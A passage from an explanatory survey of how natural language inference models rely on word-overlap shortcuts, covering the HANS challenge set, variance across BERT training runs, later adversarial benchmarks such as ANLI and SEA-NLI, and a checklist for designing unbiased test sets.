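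| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of its words | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The judges heard the actors resigned. → The judges heard the actors. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit within it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit, such as a phrase or a clause. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" appear consecutively but don't form a constituent, because the subject of "danced" is "the senator near the lawyer".

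The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because every constituent is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The subsequence heuristic is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because every unbroken stretch consists of the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of pairs separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a constituent.

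Because of this separation, a model's errors can indicate which rule it follows. Suppose a model is right about everything except the pairs on which its heuristic misleads it. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs would be:

| Heuristic the model follows | Lexical overlap group | Subsequence group | Constituent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subsequence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
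| Constituent | 100% | 100% | 0% |

### Templates and controls

A program generated the pairs from 30 templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. Every heuristic has five templates for which it gives the correct answer and five for which it does not. A template is a pair of sentence patterns with gaps for words. One of those for the subsequence heuristic is:

The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]. → The [noun 2] [verb].

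Filling the gaps with "lawyer", "by", "actor" and "ran" gives the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". The label is non-entailment because the lawyer is the one who ran. All pairs from a template have the same label, so nobody has to label them one by one.

McCoy and colleagues added two controls to rule out other explanations for a model's answers. One was to keep the sentences plausible. Swapping the subject and object of "The student read the book" produces "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without looking at the premise. They therefore chose a vocabulary in which the nouns go plausibly with the verbs, mostly people who see, advise, call or help one another. When a template needed extra words, they checked those words by hand.

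The other control concerns the grammatical patterns in which each verb appears. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each pattern that the template requires. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if its training data only included "believed" with a person as its object, never with a clause.

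### How to score a model

Coverage is 100% for every pair in HANS, so a baseline that uses coverage always predicts "entailment", whatever its cut-off. It gets all the entailment pairs right and all the misleading pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Jaccard similarity varies between pairs, but it can be higher for a misleading pair than for an entailment pair. It is 0.67 for the entailment pair about the banker in the table above and 1.0 for the misleading pair about the doctors and the lawyer.

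Several other methods also have an expected accuracy of 50%:

| Method | Entailment pairs | Misleading pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap heuristic | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guessing between two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guessing among three labels, then merging two | 33% | 67% | 50% |

An overall score of 50% means that a model cannot tell the entailments from the misleading pairs, but does not show which way it errs. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for each label, and also for each heuristic, since a model may follow one heuristic but not another. A model can score high on the misleading pairs by rejecting every pair, so that score is not enough by itself.

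HANS has only two labels because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of its pairs. With the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", the help could have been mutual, which suggests neutral. But a speaker who mentions only the judge's help implies that the actor gave none, and that could count as a contradiction under the loose standard of NLI annotation.

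A model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels, so researchers usually convert its top label to one of HANS's two, as described earlier. A model that guessed randomly among the three labels would get 67% of the misleading pairs right (last row of the table), so a score near zero is further below chance than the usual 50% line implies. McCoy and colleagues also tried merging the labels in MNLI before training, and the models still answered "entailment" for nearly every pair.

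### The results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues tested four models that had been state of the art or close to it between 2016 and 2018. They chose three of them because each represents a sentence in a way that might favour one of the heuristics. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical units. The fourth was BERT. After training on MNLI, their accuracies in percent were:

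| Model | MNLI | Entailment pairs, by heuristic | Misleading: lexical overlap | Misleading: subsequence | Misleading: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Nine of the twelve scores on misleading pairs are below 10%. The models labeled nearly every pair as entailment, as a model that followed the lexical overlap heuristic would. They were almost always right when entailment was the correct answer, so the difficulty of HANS alone does not explain the low scores.

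Comparing the models gives some information about the cause. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so whatever data it is trained on, it cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors" and has to treat the pair like a sentence repeated word for word. ESIM receives the word order but scored no better. SPINN, trained on the same pairs, did better than both on the subsequence and constituent groups, which suggests that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics if a model is able to use it.

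BERT's scores varied widely between templates. It correctly labelled 39% of the misleading pairs with conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but almost none of those with the subject and object swapped. For sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed in about half of cases, but never did so for "The lawyer danced".

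Even BERT's 39% accuracy on the misleading conjunction pairs overstates how well it handled conjunctions. On the template where the hypothesis does follow, as in "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", its accuracy was only 77%. It therefore answered "entailment" for 77% of the valid pairs and 61% of the misleading ones, a difference of 16 points. Part of its success on the misleading pairs came from being more likely to reject any pair with a conjunction, valid or not.

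One objection to these results is that a model might fail on HANS because its template sentences look nothing like MNLI. Few people would write "The tourists by the actor called the authors". *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) measured this unfamiliarity by using GPT-2, a language model, trained further on MNLI, to score how predictable each text was. Given one random text from each dataset, the score identifies the HANS text 98.3% of the time, so the premise that the two differ is correct.

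However, the difference hardly affected RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained to label MNLI pairs. Its confidence in its answers identified the HANS text only 55.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that mislabels sentences because they are strange should be less confident in its labels. The entailment pairs also control for strangeness, since they come from similar templates with the same vocabulary. These points don't fully rule out strangeness as the cause, because a model could respond to unfamiliar text by confidently answering "entailment". Even then, it would not be using the word order that determines the correct label.

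McCoy and colleagues tested particular models, and later systems need separate tests. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns against citing the failures of old models as limits of current ones. He randomly sampled ten analyses of pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On a small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a similar design, reached 96%.

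### How people score

A challenge set is a poor test of whether a model relies on a shortcut if people who read carefully also fail it. To check this, McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and from three linguists unfamiliar with HANS. Average accuracy was 76% for the workers and 97% for the linguists. Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for them.

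The workers' errors have a different pattern from the models', though. The workers were right about 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the misleading ones, while BERT, averaged over the three heuristics, was right about 97% and 12%. People who relied on overlap would have done much better on the entailment pairs than on the misleading ones, so the workers' mistakes probably have other causes, such as inattention or confusing grammar.

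The screening of participants weakens this comparison slightly. Each participant judged ten control pairs, five with identical sentences and five with a simple negation, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues discarded everyone who got a control wrong, which left 95 of 200 participants. Someone who answered "entailment" whenever two sentences looked alike would have failed the negation controls, so the screening may have removed some of the people who relied on overlap. But the discarded participants spent 4.2 seconds on each pair, against 8.9 for the others, which suggests that many were just hurrying.

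Some templates are hard because they produce garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misinterpret them at first. In "The managers heard the secretary resigned", the secretary seems to be what the managers heard until the reader reaches the last word. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) describes four types of garden-path sentence, and HANS uses three of them, each in one of its misleading subsequence templates. People sometimes keep the wrong interpretation even after finishing the sentence. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin.

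The plausibility control may make these templates harder still, because it ensures that the noun would make a sensible object for the verb. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) lists this as one of three possible reasons for such misreadings. The same study found that language models misread garden-path sentences too. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 78% of questions correctly. An error on these three templates can therefore come from the same kind of misreading that affects people, which makes it weaker evidence of an overlap shortcut.

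That explanation does not extend to the rest of HANS. It is clear without reinterpretation that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", yet BERT got every such pair wrong.

### The same model trained 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in two things set at random, the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the final layer, which chooses the label. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the misleading lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%.

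The table gives accuracies in percent for each misleading template in that group, along with BERT's results in the original HANS paper:

| Template | Example | Original | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
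| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 18 | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All five | | 16 | 5 | 28 | 55 |

The original results are below the mean on all five templates, so they made BERT look somewhat worse than it does in a typical run. Researchers who happened to get a higher-scoring run could have concluded that BERT handles swapped subjects and objects fairly well. The finding for the other two heuristics is more secure, because even the best of the 100 copies reached only 14% on the misleading subsequence pairs and 24% on the misleading constituent pairs.

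The spread also affects comparisons between training methods. The standard deviation across the 100 runs is 12 points for the misleading lexical overlap pairs. If a researcher trains one model with each of two equally good methods, the gap between the models' scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points, so a new method could appear to gain 20 points by luck. With ten runs of each method, the standard deviation of the gap between the averages falls to about 5 points.

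These differences don't show up in MNLI accuracy. Any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI development pairs on average, and there were 526 pairs that all 100 got wrong. In one of them, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals' names. The correct label is contradiction. This error resembles the ones on HANS but occurs in ordinary fiction, so it is evidence that the failures are not confined to template sentences.

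Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why HANS scores vary so much more than MNLI scores. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of pairs. The variance of the accuracy across training runs then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1 ÷ N²) × [sum of Var(Cᵢ) over all pairs + 2 × sum of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) over all i < j]

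The first sum measures how often the answers to individual pairs change from run to run. The second measures how far answers change together. Pairs from the same template share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so a run that gets one of them right tends to get the others right too. In ten runs of BERT, the square roots of the variances, in percentage points, were:

| Test set | Actual variation | Variation if pairs changed independently |
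|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| HANS, overall accuracy | 1.51 | 0.10 |

On HANS, the actual variance is about 230 times as large as it would be with independent pairs. In this respect, its 30,000 pairs are worth only about 130 independent ones, and generating more from the same templates would not help. (The overall figure of 1.51 points is much smaller than the 12 points above because it averages over all 30 templates, most of which are stable.)

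Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting results over several runs, along with both parts of the variance. They also chose the best version of each model using a separate portion of HANS instead of MNLI. This raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation stayed at about 1.5 points.

The 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pretraining as well, and accuracy on the misleading pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on which pretrained copy the NLI training started from. Two models agreed on 88% of these pairs if they shared the same pretraining and 82% if they did not. The problem still appeared in *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts, where BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% ± 0.2 on MNLI but 9.5% ± 9.8 on the misleading lexical overlap pairs. Its overall HANS score was 52.4%,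 which on its own would look like guessing.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the 100 copies fall into two groups. They took pairs of copies, A and B, and mixed their parameters in different proportions:

mixed model = α × A + (1 − α) × B, with α between 0 and 1

Mixtures of two copies generally worked about as well on MNLI as the originals when both copies did well on the misleading lexical overlap pairs, or both did badly. When one did well and the other badly, the mixtures had a higher loss. Copies in the smaller group relied on which words the sentences shared, while those in the larger group used grammatical units and were more prone to the constituent heuristic. A copy that resists one heuristic may therefore be more likely to follow another, and an overall HANS score would not show this.

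### A shortcut or missing grammar

A low score on the misleading pairs shows that a model behaves as if it followed a heuristic, but not why it does so. The model may encode the relevant grammar without using it, it may never have learned the grammar, or its training pairs may have contained too little information to rule out the heuristic.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. In their formal version, the training examples must show every operation applied to every possible input. To learn what "if A then B" means in logic, for instance, a model has to see all four combinations of true and false for A and B. If a model fails without such data, the data may be at fault rather than the model.

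HANS does not meet this standard for models trained on MNLI. The control on verbs ensures that a model has seen "believed" before a clause, but not that any training label showed what such a sentence entails. The cause of a model's errors does not matter if the question is whether that particular model can be trusted with reordered sentences, but it does matter if the question is whether that type of model can learn the distinction. Geiger and colleagues also built artificial datasets that were provably fair, and the standard neural models of the time still failed on them, so insufficient data was not the only problem.

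There is good evidence that BERT had learned more grammar than it used. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT reliably matched verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. The 100 training runs also support this conclusion, since some copies got two thirds of the swapped pairs right after training on the same data as the others. The experiment by Min and colleagues described earlier supports it too, since adding a few hundred pairs also helped BERT with other constructions.

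Passives are the exception, as they were in that experiment. None of the 100 copies scored above 4% on the misleading passive pairs, so failure on that template may reflect a lack of grammatical knowledge more than reliance on a shortcut.

A more direct approach is to look inside a trained model. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied BERT's 144 attention heads, which determine which other words the model draws on as it processes each word. They searched for small sets of heads that could reproduce the full model's answers on MNLI, repeating the search 12 times from different random starting points. With 70% of the heads removed, the reduced models still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost none of the misleading HANS pairs right.

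Nine heads appeared in every reduced model, although random selection would almost never produce even one such head. Four of them connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Matching repeated words is also a sensible first step in genuine inference, so these heads alone do not prove that BERT uses a shortcut. Stronger evidence is that a reduced model built around them keeps most of the MNLI accuracy but loses the ability to reject misleading pairs.

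Removing the nine heads from the full model made it much less accurate on the misleading pairs and did not stop it from relying on the heuristic. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT learns to match words early in training, and that the heads it later uses to handle word order depend on the results of that matching.

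## Other test sets, and how to build one

HANS only tests models on pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but most benchmark pairs overlap only partially. Other researchers have tested models on pairs with less overlap, or on pairs where word cues are useless or misleading.

### Accuracy at each level of overlap

Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the whole of SNLI. They merged contradiction and neutral into non-entailment and sorted the pairs into seven bins by coverage. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

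| Coverage | BERT: entailment | BERT: non-entailment | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
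| 0% | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The top row shows the same pattern as HANS, but on sentences that people wrote. For example, "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" does not entail "The young man is giving the old man a hug", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. The pattern is much weaker in the next bin, where BERT gets 83.0% of the non-entailments right. A low score on HANS therefore does not mean that a model answers "entailment" whenever overlap is high.

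BERT's true accuracy on non-entailments with full coverage is probably somewhat higher than 13.3%. Such pairs are rare in SNLI, so wrong labels can make up a large share of them. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI's rare groups are noisy.

As overlap falls, errors shift from non-entailments to entailments. At a coverage of 20% to 40%, BERT correctly labels 95.1% of the non-entailments but only 64.5% of the entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, because models tend to predict non-entailment when few words match. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although the two sentences share no words.

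The accuracy gap between the labels overstates the bias, because low-overlap entailments are also harder. Recognizing them requires knowledge such as that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors, whereas many low-overlap non-entailments describe a different scene. BERT's accuracy on entailments also rises from 55.5% to 61.6% when the two sentences no longer share any words, which would not happen if it relied on overlap alone.

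Rajaee and colleagues then tested three debiasing methods, which train a model to rely less on shortcuts. The first, training for longer, raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from 29.3% to 32.6%. The second, extra training on pairs that a simple model fails to learn, raised it to 55.9%. The third, called product of experts, has a small model learn the easy cues so that the main model relies on them less, and it raised accuracy to 62.2%. On low-overlap entailments, all three did about as badly as ordinary training, or worse.

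A possible reason is that the methods work partly by making models answer "non-entailment" more often. With product of experts, BERT's accuracy on the entailment pairs in HANS fell from 98.5% to 71.6%. This shift helps on misleading pairs with full overlap, but it cannot help a model that already rejects too many entailments with low overlap.

### Lowering the overlap without changing the label

A cleaner test of the reverse bias would lower a pair's overlap without changing its meaning. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues did this in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) by adding "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development sets. The added phrase is always true, so it cannot affect whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

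In one example, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent". Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowers coverage from 3 of 6 distinct words (50%) to 3 of 9 (33%).

All six models tested were less accurate on the changed pairs, by 10 to 27 percentage points. InferSent's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 50.0%. Wrong "neutral" answers rose from 35% of its errors to 86%, or from about 10% of all pairs to about 43%. People's answers on the changed pairs matched the original labels 91% of the time.

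The models may have been reacting to the strange wording instead of the lower overlap. Another test helps separate these explanations by adding the same phrase five times to the premise, where it cannot lower coverage. InferSent still lost 12 points, so strangeness or length probably explains part of its drop. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports a much sharper contrast for RoBERTa on the same sets, with accuracy of 90.6% on the original pairs, 88.0% with the longer premises and 67.9% with the longer hypotheses.

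*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) also found that the longer premises did little harm to models of this type. The paper suggests that the models give more weight to the hypothesis. Lower coverage is an equally good explanation, and these tests cannot show which is correct.

Training on the added phrase does not solve the problem. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple neural network on MNLI plus a copy of each pair with "and false is not true" added to the end of the hypothesis. It scored 68.9% on test pairs with that phrase, but only 49.0% on pairs with "green is not red" instead. The network learned to ignore one particular phrase but did not learn to ignore irrelevant words in general.

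### Keeping the words and changing the label

The opposite approach is to keep the words fixed and change the label. Dasgupta and colleagues did this with the comparisons described earlier, of which they built three types with 14,670 pairs each. With the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the hypotheses are:

| Type | Entailment | Contradiction | InferSent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
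| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. | 50.4% |
| "Less" | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. | 50.4% |
| "Not" | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. | 45.2% |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words, so a program that ignores word order cannot score above 50%. This limit is more informative than the score of a typical bag-of-words model, which uses the words but not their order. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that such models usually average the word embeddings, which loses some information about the words themselves. A model can therefore beat them without using word order.

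In the same-words type, the entailed hypothesis is an exact copy of the premise, so a program could get every pair right by checking whether the sentences are identical. The "not" type prevents this because the contradiction stays closer to the premise's word order than the entailment does. InferSent labeled those contradictions "entailment" more often than it did the true entailments. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that it treats a change in word order as a sign against entailment.

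Reordering the words in ordinary captions also produces a useful test set. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, swapped the subject and object in 971 SNLI premises and used the results as hypotheses. Seven models predicted "entailment" for 85% to 99.7% of the pairs. People chose "entailment" for 2% and "contradiction" for 84%.

They also made pairs by attaching the same adjective to a different noun in each sentence. Most of these are neutral, since a small dog chasing a cat neither implies nor rules out a dog chasing a small cat. After extra training on swapped subjects and objects, ESIM got 99.1% of the swapped pairs right but only 6.5% of the adjective pairs, up from 4.8% before that training. A high score on one kind of reordering is therefore weak evidence that a model understands word order in general.

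Swapping the premise and hypothesis also changes the label without changing the words. In their test of numerical reasoning, Naik and colleagues started from sentences such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Replacing "350" with "less than 750" gives an entailed hypothesis with 80% coverage. Swapping the two sentences gives a neutral pair with 92% coverage, so overlap predicts the wrong label. None of the six models scored above chance, and 78% of the errors that the best and worst models shared were "entailment" answers.

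### Keeping only the pairs that a model gets wrong

Templates and fixed edits test one pattern at a time. To find more varied pairs, Nie and colleagues selected them from existing benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on three kinds of clue: the words in the premise, the words in the hypothesis, and pairs of words with one from each sentence. It had no information about word order. They then gave each test pair a score:

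misleading score = the highest probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label

A high score means that the words suggest a wrong answer. In one such pair, the premise and hypothesis use "not standing" and "sitting" for the same state, but "not" and the contrast between the two verbs suggest a contradiction. In SNLI's development set, 999 pairs had a score of at least 0.7:

| Method | All pairs | Misleading pairs |
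|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2% | 55.3% |
| ESIM, trained with the words in random order | 86.8% | 45.5% |
| ESIM, without the layers that read word order | 82.4% | 40.5% |
| One human annotator | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Majority baseline | 33.8% | 43.3% |

Shuffling the words during training lowers ESIM's score by only 1.4 points on the full set but by almost 10 on the misleading pairs, so most of the benefit of word order doesn't show up on the full set. However, the misleading pairs were not selected for overlap alone, because the classifier also uses cues such as "not". They probably also include labelling errors, since a simple classifier will often confidently disagree with a wrong label. The lower human score on these pairs fits this explanation.

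The score can also show that a pair is easier than it looks. The classifier correctly judged from the words alone that "We can't not go to sleep" entails "We have to go to sleep", although this seems to require understanding double negation.

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) replaces the simple classifier with a strong model and has people search for its mistakes. Nie and colleagues gave each writer a passage and a label. The writer wrote a hypothesis to fit that label and saw the label the model predicted. If the model was right, the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the label before the pair could enter the development or test set.

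The first of three rounds targeted a version of BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. The next two targeted RoBERTa, whose training data also included the pairs from earlier rounds. One passage describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian politician whose younger brother was a novelist. The hypothesis is "Kota Ramakrishna Karanth has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". The model predicted "entailment", but the correct label is neutral because nothing in the passage indicates whether the brother was also a politician. Coverage is 9/11, or 82%.

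After training on all three rounds and several other datasets, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the ANLI test set, compared with about 91% on MNLI. The writers could use any weakness they found, so the low score doesn't show that overlap caused the errors. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled the kinds of reasoning needed for all 3,200 development pairs. Between 58% and 64% of the pairs in each round required outside facts or a judgment of plausibility. Only 26% to 30% fell into a category that includes reordered sentences, wordplay and implied meanings.

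The content also depends on the target model. Pairs involving numbers made up 41% of the first round and 20% of the third. Williams and colleagues expected this kind of change because a model trained on earlier rounds should be harder to fool in the same way. The third round also used passages from fiction, news and other sources, which may contain fewer dates than Wikipedia.

### How the designers of SEA-NLI filtered their pairs

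*SEA-NLI* combines automatic writing with selection by model error. The benchmark tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. For example, "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" contradicts "Dan bought a bedding item", because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. The designers built it in five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote premises for 7,904 Wikipedia topics and one hypothesis per label for each premise, which makes 23,712 pairs. The prompt banned high overlap in entailments and simple negation in contradictions. It also limited the difference in length between hypotheses for the same premise to four words.
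2. A logistic regression classifier predicted each label from the words in the English version. The designers rejected every pair it got right.
3. They also rejected every pair that DeBERTa-v3, an existing NLI model, got right.
4. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs under stricter rules, and the new versions went through both filters again. Only 2.07% of pairs passed in the first round, and each later round added between 0.8% and 1.3%.
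5. Native speakers from the eight countries checked the result. They changed 8.89% of the labels.

DeBERTa-v3 can get a pair right through a shortcut, by luck or by ordinary inference, and the filter rejects the pair in all three cases. The designers therefore went too far in reasoning that, because the model lacks knowledge of these cultures, any pair it gets right must be solvable through a shortcut.

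The finished benchmark has a normal set of 1,443 pairs from the first round and a hard set of 717 rewritten pairs. Entailments still have the highest average overlap after filtering. The designers tested their overlap rule, described earlier, on the English text. They also tested a length rule, which predicts entailment for the longest hypotheses, contradiction for the middle ones and neutral for the shortest. The scores are F1 averages weighted by how common each label is:

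| Rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 56.95% | 54.09% | 39.66% |
| Length of hypothesis | 51.02% | 39.02% | 54.04% |

The overlap rule loses only three points on the normal set, possibly because most of the pairs in it would not have passed both filters. Only 492 pairs passed both in the first round, but the normal set has three hypotheses for each of 481 premises. The designers may have kept all three hypotheses whenever one of them passed.

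Overlap is a much weaker cue on the hard set, but length is a stronger one. The length rule beats three neural models trained on older NLI data, which score between 44% and 53% on the English version. One of these models is closely related to the DeBERTa model used as a filter, so the selection partly explains its low score.

### Why removing one cue can strengthen another

*SEA-NLI* attributes the stronger length cue to the mix of labels. The normal set has equal numbers of each label, but the hard set has more entailments, and the length rule predicts entailment for the longest hypotheses. The mix can greatly affect weighted F1. A rule that always answers "entailment" scores 16.7% if the labels are equally common, but 45% if entailments make up 60% of the pairs.

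Rewriting may also have contributed to the length rule's gain. An entailed hypothesis that cannot reuse the premise's words has to paraphrase them, and paraphrases are often longer. The average length of the accepted premises and hypotheses increased with every round of rewriting. Without the rule's results for each label, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from longer entailments and how much from the label mix.

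Filtering by a model's errors creates another cue. If a filter keeps only the pairs it gets wrong, its answer is never correct on the pairs that remain. A program that runs the filter and guesses between the other two labels will be right half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. If there were only two labels, it would always be right. Corrections by native speakers weaken this cue in the hard set of *SEA-NLI* but probably do not remove it. The cue does not help a model that has never seen filtered pairs, but a model trained on them could learn it.

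Reordering words can introduce a different problem by making the label predictable from the hypothesis alone. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* describes a program that turned SNLI hypotheses into passives and swapped the two participants, producing sentences such as "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". A hypothesis-only baseline trained on such sentences labelled 96% of them correctly, because their absurdity was enough to identify the contradiction. When the program swapped the names of two people instead, another hypothesis-only baseline labelled only 16% correctly.

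That difference affects what the test measures. After training on the new pairs, ESIM scored 98% on the swapped passives but 62% on the swapped names. The 62% is imprecise because there were only 69 test pairs with swapped names, and few for training. Still, much of the 98% could come from recognising absurd sentences.

A hypothesis-only baseline can miss such cues if it was not trained on the new data. On ANLI, a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% across the three rounds, no better than guessing. When the training data included ANLI, it scored 50%, 46% and 43%. The cues learned from SNLI and MNLI did not help on ANLI, but the new hypotheses contained other cues that the model could learn. In the last two rounds, the full model scored only about two points higher than this baseline.

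*SEA-NLI* reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% and concludes that the benchmark is robust to simple cues. But it tested general language models that had not been trained on the benchmark. A model that sees no premise may sensibly answer "neutral" almost every time, which would also produce a low weighted F1. The scores therefore do not rule out cues that a trained classifier could find.

### A checklist for a new test set

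Designers should run these checks on the unfiltered pairs and repeat all of them after each round of filtering or rewriting:

1. **Label counts.** Report how common each label is, along with the majority baseline. If filtering changes the mix, restore the balance or use balanced accuracy.
2. **Overlap by label.** Report the average and spread of coverage and Jaccard similarity for each label. Equal averages are not enough, because one label could have both the highest and the lowest scores.
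3. **Similarity-only baseline.** Choose the cut-offs on separate pairs and try all six ways of assigning three labels to the bands. A rule with a fixed order can seem to fail when filtering has merely reversed the cue.
4. **Length-only baseline.** Use the length of the hypothesis, then add the difference in length between the two sentences.
5. **Hypothesis-only baseline.** Train it on the new benchmark's own pairs. If there are too few for a separate training set, split them into parts and test on each part after training on the rest.
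6. **Human accuracy.** Have people who did not write the pairs label them again, since filters that keep a model's errors also keep wrong labels.

If any baseline improves after filtering, the designers have replaced one shortcut with another and need to revise the pairs before using them to compare models.

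## Testing large language models

The models discussed so far learned NLI from SNLI or MNLI, where high overlap usually goes with entailment. Large language models can do the task without that training. A user prompts the model with the two sentences and a question such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?", and the model generates an answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the new pair, while a few-shot prompt also contains a few solved examples.

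A prompted model may not have learned a benchmark's shortcuts, but further training can teach them. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models use a cue based on how common the words in the two sentences are, and that training on NLI data strengthens it. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model given ordinary training on a small part of MNLI got only 39.2% and 45.1% of the misleading HANS pairs right.

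Prompting also introduces two problems. One is contamination, where the model's web training text included the benchmark, perhaps with its labels. The other is answer preference, where the model favours one answer word regardless of the sentence pair. A model that always answers "entailment" gets every misleading HANS pair wrong, just as a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic does.

### Sensitivity, reliance and error

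Studies of overlap in language models report three different findings, which need different evidence:

| Finding | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Something in the model changes when overlap changes. | Internal representations or answer probabilities for sentences with the same meaning and different overlap |
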